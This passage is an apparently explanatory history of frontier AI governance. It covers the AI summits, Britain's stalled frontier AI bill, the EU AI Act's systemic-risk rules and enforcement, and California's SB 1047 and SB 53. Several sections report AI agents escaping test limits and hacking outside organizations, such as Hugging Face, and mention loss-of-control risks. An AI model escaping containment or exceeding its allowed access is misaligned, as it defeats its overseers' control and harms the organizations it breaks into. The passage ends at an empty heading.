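| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Support for safety institutes and an international network among them |
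| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Published safety frameworks, with thresholds for severe risk |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Plan to develop shared thresholds for severe risk |

None of the five is legally binding. The companies' promise did change what they published, though the quality is poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The median score was about 18 percent, and a company that matched the best of its peers on every point would have scored 54 percent. California's SB 53 later made such frameworks mandatory for the largest developers.

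### Legacy and industry influence

Early assessments of the Bletchley summit were mostly favorable. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called it a "major diplomatic breakthrough", while acknowledging that it had not come close to solving every problem. Gill (2023), in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, judged the summit's results to be near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier.

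Gill also thought the effort suggested that Sunak was thinking about his legacy, and perhaps his next job. Sunak was far behind in the polls, with an election due within about a year, and his deferential public interview with Elon Musk after the summit encouraged talk of a career in Silicon Valley. Before the summit, Gill had argued that AI safety would win few votes, so Sunak should be taken at his word that he thought it mattered. That is a fair reply to the charge of electioneering, but a politician who expects to lose may care more about legacy than votes. The prediction that he would move to California proved wrong, as Fortune (2026) noted, although he later advised two AI companies. Neither motive would change how real the risks were or how useful the institute was.

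The charge that the summit favored large companies is more serious. Amba Kak, executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told Perrigo that there had been a "complete industry capture" of the debate. She feared rules that would strengthen the leading companies. Vidushi Marda, a delegate from the nonprofit REAL ML, objected that most of the civil society groups present were American or British and could see little of the important decision-making.

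In remarks published by ITPro Today, Hassabis defended the focus on extreme risks, arguing that it would be unwise to leave them until human-level AI was nearly here. But he ran one of the companies concerned. The institute itself was a better defense for Sunak, because it gave the government expertise that only the companies had possessed. The dispute over weights also suggests that officials wanted more than the industry would give. Still, the outcome favored the companies, which got a prominent role at the summit, no new legal duties, and a testing body that depended on their cooperation.

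### Paris and New Delhi

At Bletchley, Sunak secured agreement on further summits in South Korea and France, and each new host could choose a different emphasis. The emphasis began to shift while he was still in office, when the leaders' declaration in Seoul treated innovation and inclusivity as goals alongside safety.

France called its meeting in February 2025 the AI Action Summit. Neither the United States nor Britain signed its declaration, and Vice President JD Vance warned there that regulation would slow innovation. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the Global South and focused on who could benefit from AI. Influence's *February AI policy update* (2026) summarizes the progression as "from safety to action to impact". It also cites Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute, who saw the wider participation as a strength, but one that made it harder to focus.

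Sunak told Tools and Weapons that the Paris summit had felt like a slight move away from the Bletchley agenda. He attributed the shift to a new American administration that saw safety as an obstacle to growth, and to people who had made the security agenda partisan by stretching it to cover social questions. He did not object to the changing themes in general, and praised the Indian summit for its attention to health care, education and agriculture in poorer countries.

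Sunak's departure probably mattered less than the American election and the decision to rotate hosts. A British prime minister still committed to the subject could have argued for safety in Paris, but would not have controlled the agenda. The scientific report has kept closer to its original purpose. Bengio led more than a hundred expert authors in writing a second full edition in 2026, which covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them.

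## British ministers and backbenchers after Sunak, 2024–2026

Labour won the July 2024 general election with a manifesto that pledged "binding regulation" for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models, the kind of law Sunak had ruled out. Its majority was large enough to pass a bill without help from any other party. More than two years later, under a second Labour prime minister, Britain still has no law on frontier AI.

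### Labour's delayed bill

Ministers first showed hesitation within two weeks of the election. In the King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for the coming session of Parliament, they promised only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for the most powerful AI models. None of the bills they listed dealt with AI.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was more definite that November, when he said he would legislate within the next year to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. The bill would have been fairly modest, since it would mostly have put existing practice into law.

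In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had postponed the government's planned AI bill, partly to stay in step with the Trump administration and partly because they feared it might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, was planning a broader bill for a later session that would also cover copyright. This probably made agreement harder, because AI companies and the creative industries were already fighting over whether developers could train models on copyrighted work without permission. Kyle moved to another department in September 2025 without introducing a bill.

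Parliament never got to vote on Labour's plan. Every obstacle was inside the government, where ministers can drop a promise without a vote or public explanation.

### From safety to security

Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 13, 2025, two days after Britain declined to sign the Paris summit declaration. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), the government had until then understood AI safety to mean preventing and mitigating both accidental and deliberate harm from AI. "Security" more often means protection against deliberate harm.

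The institute gave up its work on social harms. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, lists bias and the manipulation of public opinion among the subjects the institute had studied under Sunak, and it had invited grant applications on both. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and added a criminal misuse team that works with the Home Office, the interior ministry. On the same day, the government agreed to explore using Anthropic's models in public services, which made it a partner of a company whose models the institute tests.

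Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, insisted that it had focused on security from the start. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that the government risked leaving a range of harms unaddressed. Hogarth was right about the largest part of his institute's work, which since 2023 had included testing whether AI models could help people with weapons and cyberattacks, but Sunak had also assigned it social questions.

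Meyer also thought, wrongly, that the institute was no longer concerned with AI escaping human control. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (August 2026) described the institute's findings on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) crossing boundaries during cybersecurity tests. By November the institute was warning the prime minister about loss of control.

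The new name did not change the institute's legal position either. It still cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They still consider it highly effective. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But they warn that its access to unreleased models has come under threat. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as treading a "delicate path" as calls for regulation grow, while it keeps Britain in touch with developments in the United States and China.

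### Voluntary testing under strain

Kanishka Narayan, who became AI minister in September 2025, at first defended an approach close to Sunak's. In a written answer that November, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he said the vast majority of AI, including agents, should be regulated "at the point of use". This means a medical regulator oversees AI in hospitals and a financial regulator oversees it in banks. According to Westminster Brief, he repeated the phrase in the Commons in May 2026 and also cited the AI Security Institute and the growth of a private industry that checks AI systems.

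Regulation at the point of use does little to address harm that a model causes before anyone has put it to use. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test. Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised the case in a letter to Narayan on September 4 and asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Narayan had defended voluntary testing in August but, as eWEEK reported, would not rule out making it a legal requirement.

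On September 7 he made a written statement to Parliament (HCWS314) about agents acting beyond their instructions. A written statement records the government's position but imposes no duty on anyone.

Narayan had gained influence by then. In May he held the lowest ministerial rank, but by September Andy Burnham, who became Labour leader and prime minister in 2026, had promoted him to minister of state attending cabinet. This meant he could argue for a bill when cabinet decided what to put before Parliament, though he still needed his colleagues' agreement.

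### Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence

The day after Narayan's statement, the Labour backbencher Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill, which would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems" (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the bill to a similar effort in the United States and to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control.

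The measure would apply a ban at each of three stages, so a company could not avoid it by training a system abroad and running it in Britain. Most other frontier AI measures let companies build powerful models if they meet certain conditions.

Such a ban depends on how it defines superintelligence, which usually means an AI system that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A regulator can estimate the computation used to train a model before training is finished, but it can measure the model's abilities only once the model exists, which may be too late for a ban meant to prevent its creation. A workable ban would need some earlier sign, such as the amount of computation or evidence that AI systems were improving themselves, though any such sign would catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

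The bill has very little chance of becoming law. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law and ask the Commons for permission to introduce it. The Commons often gives permission without a vote, so getting it is little evidence of support. The bill was due for its second reading, the first debate on its principle, on Friday, November 13. The Commons takes backbench bills on Fridays, starting with those whose sponsors won a place in an annual ballot. If a bill is still waiting when time runs out, one MP can block it by calling "object". A backbench bill normally needs the government's help to get past this point, and the government had already refused.

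On September 11 more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Burnham, asking him to back Sobel's bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek an international agreement. ControlAI, a campaign group, published the letter. The signatories came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. They included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

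The list is more impressive for its breadth than its length, since 70 signatories are only about one in twenty members of the two houses. Signing also carried little political risk, because peers never face election and no MP had to vote against their party. Sobel went further by putting forward a bill. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, planned to use a Commons debate on October 26 to call for binding rules and restrictions on superintelligence, according to Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*. Such a debate can oblige a minister to answer, but it does not produce a bill.

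Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) six days after he introduced the bill. The report is mainly about discrimination, privacy and redress. The committee also found that no single body coordinates AI regulation in Britain, and that developers have too much freedom to pass legal liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Both findings apply to frontier models as well.

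### Narayan's case against a bill

Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence. He told an audience at Labour's autumn conference that the country lacked the energy and data centers to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He therefore saw no point in "a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*.

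John Buyers, a partner at the law firm CMS, told Tech Policy Press that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed. If it copies material without permission, the owners may sue, but it is unlikely to be committing a crime. The courts have not settled much. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI over the training of an image generator, but dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

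The argument about data centers is stronger, but it covers only the first of the three activities in Sobel's bill. A British company or public body could still run a system that someone else had built abroad. And if nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, the country would lose almost nothing by forbidding it. The better objection is that a ban would prevent very little if Britain acted alone.

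Narayan made a more careful case on October 12 in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), a speech at Imperial College London. He recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until the state appointed inspectors in 1833. In his view, Britain needs both laws and institutions that understand the technology. He also argued that no country could isolate itself from AI while developers elsewhere released capable models openly.

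His historical example partly weakens his argument. The inspectors of 1833 relied on an Act of Parliament that gave them the right to enter factories and enforce rules. The AI Security Institute has the expertise but no right of entry. The point about borders is sound for models that anyone can download, but a law could still set conditions for companies that sell access to their models in Britain. The EU's AI Act does this for providers wherever they are based. Britain is a smaller market, so there is a greater risk that a company would delay a release rather than comply.

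Narayan has never ruled out a law. In a letter of September 23, he told Liam Byrne, a Labour MP and committee chair, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions" under consideration (Narayan, 2026). In the October speech, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary". He has not said what would make legislation necessary, so nobody can hold him to the promise.

### The Byrne committee's ten gaps

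Byrne chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which scrutinizes the department responsible for AI. Seven of its eleven members are Labour MPs. The committee opened a long-term inquiry on October 13 by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then questioned representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then the institute and senior officials (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026)).

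Its first report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), came out on November 18. The committee praises the AI Security Institute but points out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, the members warn, does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety. They identify ten gaps:

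1. The government has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable.
2. It has no legal power to demand access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
4. Controls are too weak on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. They do not have to report incidents.
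7. The state has no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that cannot be reversed, as when a developer publishes a model's weights.
9. People harmed by AI have inadequate routes to compensation, and liability is unclear.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

Several of these have counterparts in the California and Illinois laws. The seventh would go further than either state's law, and possibly further than the temporary suspensions in the FRONTIER Act. To close this gap, Britain would have to give some public authority the power to stop a model, which would change that authority's relationship with the companies. Developers cooperate with the institute partly because it cannot use its findings against them. A regulator would have to compel them by law to provide the same information.

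The committee thinks one law would not be enough. It wants targeted legislation, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. It also makes an economic case, which may appeal more to ministers. It interprets OECD estimates to mean that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to the British economy, but argues that businesses and the public will be slow to adopt systems they do not trust. The members concede that firms in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

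A select committee can question ministers and embarrass them, but it cannot introduce a government bill or make ministers accept its advice. By convention the government replies within two months, so this reply should come by mid-January 2027.

### Burnham's line in the sand

Burnham gave a partial answer much sooner. On November 30 he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of committee chairs who question the prime minister, and Byrne asked him about companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham read from a letter the AI Security Institute (2026) had sent him the day before. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. PoliticsHome's *Andy Burnham Warns AI Could Grow Faster Than We Can Control It* (2026) led with that warning.

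He proposed four principles for an international agreement, according to *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript of the exchange (Byrne, 2026). People must be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts, perhaps working inside the companies, must be able to check how developers manage risk. AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. Burnham also credited Sunak with founding the institute, which he called a "global asset".

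These are so far only words, though they are more specific than those in the Bletchley Declaration. Byrne welcomed them as close to his committee's own. He then asked whether the companies would accept them, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham answered that people in the leading companies were themselves worried and had told him governments needed to step in. This suggests they would welcome talks, but a company can support rules in general and still refuse to disclose information its competitors want.

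Burnham backed the words with measures that, like Sunak's, need no new law. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency. The institute will publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. The latest budget added £500 million for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils.

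The only bill Burnham promised to pass, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, aims to protect the targets of cyberattacks. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centers and managed IT providers, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham told the committee that organizations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But the bill would not require AI developers to test models, disclose dangerous results or delay releases, and Burnham announced no other bill that would.

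His plan therefore depends heavily on other governments. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports using the G20 presidency to seek global guardrails but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. Even if both agreed to the compact, it would not bind companies in Britain, because international agreements do not change British law until Parliament legislates. Ministers would still need to introduce a bill like the one Labour promised in 2024.

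## European Parliament co-rapporteurs and the AI Act's systemic-risk rules

The EU already has the kind of law that British ministers keep postponing. Since August 2025 its AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that fail to comply. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained none of these duties. Negotiators added them later, and co-rapporteurs Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache led the negotiations for the European Parliament.

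Benifei, an Italian social democrat, and Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, were co-rapporteurs because two committees were in charge of the bill, one for the internal market and one for civil liberties.

### A bill about uses

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by their intended use. It banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones and required disclosure for some others. The Commission estimated that high-risk uses would make up 5 to 15 percent of all AI applications. Nearly all the duties fell on the company that built a system for a particular purpose, while the supplier of the underlying model only had to cooperate with that company. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the negotiations, the drafters mostly had narrow models in mind, such as image classifiers.

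A model that can write code, answer medical questions and screen job applications has no single purpose, so it fitted badly into this scheme. In a policy brief announced by the Mozilla Foundation, AI researchers objected that the draft effectively exempted the developers of such models from several requirements.

The member governments dealt with general-purpose AI first. The Council's presidency rotates every six months, and the country holding it negotiates for all the others. Slovenia, which held it in late 2021, excluded general-purpose AI from the bill. France then added a section on it. Under the Czech presidency, the Council settled its position on December 6, 2022, less than a week after the release of ChatGPT. Its text extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. A developer could avoid these duties by forbidding high-risk uses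 in its terms of service.

Parliament was slower, and so had time to react to ChatGPT before it took a position.

### Parliament's position on foundation models

The co-rapporteurs presented their approach to general-purpose AI in March 2023 (Fortune, 2023). A month later, they and ten colleagues published an open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (Members of the European Parliament, 2023). It responded to a letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that called for a six-month pause in developing powerful AI. The members shared some of the institute's concerns but thought parts of its letter alarmist. They promised to use the AI Act to set rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", which are large models that others can adapt to many tasks. They also asked the presidents of the European Commission and the United States to convene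 a global summit.

Most of the signatories were shadow rapporteurs, who follow a bill for their political groups, and they ranged from the Greens to the conservative ECR group. Who signed mattered more than the wording, because anyone trying to remove the new rules in Parliament would have needed help from people who had just publicly committed to those rules.

The committees agreed on a text in May 2023. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, called the duties on foundation models perhaps the most significant change from the earlier drafts. Parliament adopted its position on June 14. It would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have had to involve independent experts and document any risks they could not remove. Developers of models that generate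 text or images would have had to disclose that the content was AI-generated, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish summaries of the copyrighted material in the training data.

These duties applied to foundation models of every size. Parliament also placed them in the part of the bill on high-risk uses, which made the text inconsistent. Catastrophic risk was only one of Parliament's concerns, and the list of risks did not single out weapons or loss of control.

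### Resistance from France, Germany and Italy

Parliament gave up its universal rules in the autumn. At a trilogue on October 24, negotiators moved toward a tiered approach, with stricter duties only for the most powerful models. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) pointed out that these duties would fall mainly on leading developers from outside Europe. Spain, which then held the Council presidency, circulated a draft on November 5 that set special obligations for "high-impact" models. Three days later, the co-rapporteurs' offices sent other members a reaction and criteria for identifying the models concerned.

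The talks stalled on November 10. Germany, France and Italy, the EU's largest economies, refused to accept tighter rules for foundation models (Bareis 2023) and proposed that developers write codes of conduct instead. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, their plan had no penalties at first and would have added them only after systematic breaches of the codes and an analysis of what had gone wrong.

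The dispute split industry as well as governments. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM, 2023) described the positions on December 1. The French developer Mistral AI complained loudly about the compliance burden, and other developers opposed the tiers through DigitalEurope, a trade association. But the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, wanted requirements on foundation models. Its members build products on other companies' models, and without such requirements they could be responsible for faults they had no way to find.

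The Commission offered a compromise on November 19 that kept the tiers and added codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Negotiators met again on December 6 and reached a deal on December 8. The deal made the duties binding and let developers use a code to show that they complied, so the three governments got their codes but not the voluntary system they had wanted.

Many people and institutions share the credit for these rules. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* describes the agreement as guided by the Commission and Spain's proposals, with much of its substance from Parliament and its structure from the Council. AI governance researchers suggested the compute threshold late in the process, and negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26 operations before choosing 10^25. Even without Benifei and Tudorache, the Act would probably have covered these models in some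 way, since the Council had included them in 2022. It is less certain that the duties would have been binding, because Parliament had agreed to support binding duties when the Council was divided, and no law could pass without Parliament's consent.

Parliament approved the final text on March 13, 2024, by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed on May 21.

### How the Act classes a model

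The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which has the current text, sets out two ways a general-purpose model can enter the systemic-risk class. The model may have "high-impact capabilities", meaning they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Or the Commission may decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. In making this decision, it considers factors such as the size and quality of the training data, the number of business and individual users, how autonomously the model can act and what tools it can use.

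Because capabilities are hard to measure in advance, the Act sets the presumption at 10^25 training operations. The count is cumulative. According to the Act's recitals, introductory notes that guide how courts read a law, it includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training material that another model has produced (Council of the EU, 2024). The European Commission (2024) estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and that only "a handful of companies" were developing such models. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

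Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips for 25 days, or 2.16 million seconds, and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second in practice. Pre-training then takes 8.64 × 10^24 operations. The company also uses an older model to write training examples and then fine-tunes the new one.

| Stage | Operations | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.64 × 10^24 | 8.64 × 10^24 |
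| Generating synthetic data | 0.60 × 10^24 | 9.24 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.00 × 10^24 | 10.24 × 10^24 |

Pre-training alone leaves the model below the threshold, but its total training compute is 1.024 × 10^25 FLOP, just above it. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. Because the company has to reserve chips months ahead, it will usually know before training ends. In the same notice, it can argue that the model's particular characteristics justify an exception. If the Commission rejects this argument, the full duties apply once the model is on the EU market. The model's training compute is about a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

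### The added duties and the fines

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, in addition to its copyright duties. Providers of models with systemic risk have four further obligations, which are in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*:

- **Evaluation.** They must evaluate the model with standardized, up-to-date methods and document their adversarial tests.
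- **Risk mitigation.** They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether these come from developing the model, selling it or using it.
- **Incident reporting.** They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, along with possible corrective measures. Where appropriate, they must also inform national authorities.
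- **Cybersecurity.** They must protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, for example against the theft of its weights.

The recitals list the dangers that legislators had in mind, including help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that copy themselves or escape human control. The list also includes bias, disinformation and harm to privacy. A provider that publishes its model's weights under an open-source license is exempt from some of the ordinary transparency duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

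The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can impose the same fine for giving misleading answers, ignoring a request for information, or denying it access to a model it wants to evaluate, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The Commission must hear the company before fining it, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's limit is $1 million per violation, regardless of company size.

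### Objections to the rules

The governments that resisted in 2023 feared that the rules would hold back European companies such as Mistral, whose American rivals were already ahead. In response, Stanford CRFM assessed a list of proposed transparency duties and rated the cost of most as minimal and of a few, such as describing data sources, as modest. It could not estimate the cost of the stricter duties for the top tier but expected it to be small compared with the cost of building such a model. These estimates left out legal fees, which may be a large part of the expense for a young company. Still, the tiers address much of the objection, because a European company pays for the heavier duties only when it trains models of the same class as the American leaders. Mistral later signed the code of practice, which suggests it found the burden acceptable, though a company may also sign because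 its customers expect it.

The compute threshold is the weakest part of the design. In a paper to negotiators, Google (2023) called thresholds based on compute, training data or user numbers unsuitable. It wanted to limit regulation to high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice for the most advanced models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* predicts that the threshold will become less useful over time, because smaller models with better training data can outperform larger ones. If the company in the example got the same capabilities from half the computation, its model would fall below 10^25 but be just as dangerous.

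Stanford CRFM preferred to measure impact, for example by counting a model's users or the applications that depend on it. That works well for harms that grow with use, such as bias, but poorly for catastrophic ones. A model with few users could still help one of them make a weapon, and a regulator that waits for evidence of impact may be too late. Compute is a more timely measure because a developer knows it before release, and the Commission can still designate smaller models that are equally capable. But officials must first notice such a model and have the staff to examine it.

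Some critics also saw the rules as a late addition that did not belong in a law about uses of AI. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* argues that the rules extend the Act's risk-based approach, because a systemic risk by its nature is not confined to one use. But the rules were written in haste, which left gaps. The paper finds it unclear how "high-impact capabilities" relate to dangerous ones, or why legislators settled on 10^25 when the researchers who proposed a threshold had used 10^26 as their example. After the law passed, the European Commission still had its research service studying how to classify models.

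### The code of practice

The Act states its duties in a few lines, and a code of practice turns them into specific steps. Following the code is voluntary, but a company that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

In March 2025 several of the Act's negotiators, including Benifei, complained to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about the code's third draft. The draft required developers to assess risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy largely optional. The negotiators argued that a code could not narrow a law that Parliament and the Council had agreed. Their complaint concerned the wider definition of systemic risk that had helped to hold Parliament's majority together. It had little to do with catastrophic risk, which the draft covered.

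The Commission published the final code in July 2025, shortly before the duties took effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed, according to Tech Policy Press. When enforcement began a year later, the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* listed threats to fundamental rights among the dangers that providers of the most advanced models must address, along with weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control.

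### The simplification package

The Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act in November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify EU digital law. Parliament adopted the resulting package on June 16, 2026, and the Council adopted it on June 29 (Council of the EU, 2026). The package postponed the duties for high-risk uses but did not weaken the systemic-risk rules. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the amendments skip from Article 50 to Article 56, leaving unchanged the articles that classify models with systemic risk and set their duties.

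As a result, the systemic-risk rules, which critics called a late addition, took effect before much of the original law. This is probably because they affect only a few, mostly foreign, companies, while the high-risk rules apply to businesses and public bodies in every member state.

The package also strengthened the AI Office, which now has sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its underlying model. The office can inspect those companies' premises and recover enforcement costs from any that break the rules. A new clause requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources", but this is subject to the normal budget process, so no particular sum is guaranteed.

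### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on developers applied for a year before anyone could enforce them. Until August 2, 2026, the AI Office could only talk to companies informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Since then it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and order changes, and the Commission can restrict a model's sale in the EU. Models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

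The first test came just before the deadline. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. By July 31 the Commission was in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). On August 26 a Commission spokesman said the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

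In October, Virkkunen said the questions covered external evaluation, the monitoring of how people use models, and the security of models, including whether developers run them in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over some documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

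On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission wanted to know, among other things, whether the agents had hit any organization based in the EU (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

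The legal case is uncertain because both incidents happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market, so some lawyers conclude that the incidents fall outside the law. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Act gives this argument some support because the duty to reduce risk covers risks from a model's development. The Commission's position would be strongest if the escaped models were already on the market or were versions of models that were, and weak if they were entirely new and unreleased.

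This is a serious gap for catastrophic risk, because a model that escapes human control may well do so inside the company, before release. If the courts read the exemption broadly, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to close the gap.

Staffing is another limit. The AI Office has more than 140 employees. Just over 40 work in its safety unit, and most of them have technical backgrounds. Virkkunen gave these figures in reply to a question from the Polish MEP Piotr Müller, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission also plans a separate EU capacity for evaluating models but does not expect it to operate until 2027 (European Commission, 2026).

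### Who defends the rules now

Virkkunen is now the most important defender of the systemic-risk rules. In her July 2026 *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, she called the AI Act the world's strongest framework for protecting people from the potential risks of advanced AI. She took over responsibility for technology after Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had helped negotiate the Act, resigned in 2024. She did not write the rules and has also overseen the effort to simplify them, so her support may depend more on how enforcement goes than the co-rapporteurs' did. The Trump administration increasingly criticizes European digital regulation, and an investigation of two leading American companies could add to the dispute.

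Tudorache has left Parliament. Benifei remains, and he and Michael McNamara, an Irish liberal, have led the working group that monitors how the Commission applies the Act. Its members can question Virkkunen and publicize delays, but only the Commission can open an investigation or impose a fine.

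## Scott Wiener's two California bills

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote two California bills on frontier AI. The legislature approved the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Exactly one year later, Newsom signed the second, SB 53, which required much less of AI companies. It was the first American law on frontier AI, and it came more than a year after the EU adopted its AI Act.

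Wiener represents San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. He had already written California's 2018 net neutrality law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025). In 2023, people working on AI in the city told him they were worried about AI safety, and that September he published an outline of a bill. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

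The bill's official sponsors were three advocacy groups: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which works on catastrophic risk; Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy; and Encode Justice, a youth organization. In California, a bill's sponsors are outside organizations that help develop it and campaign for it.

### What SB 1047 required

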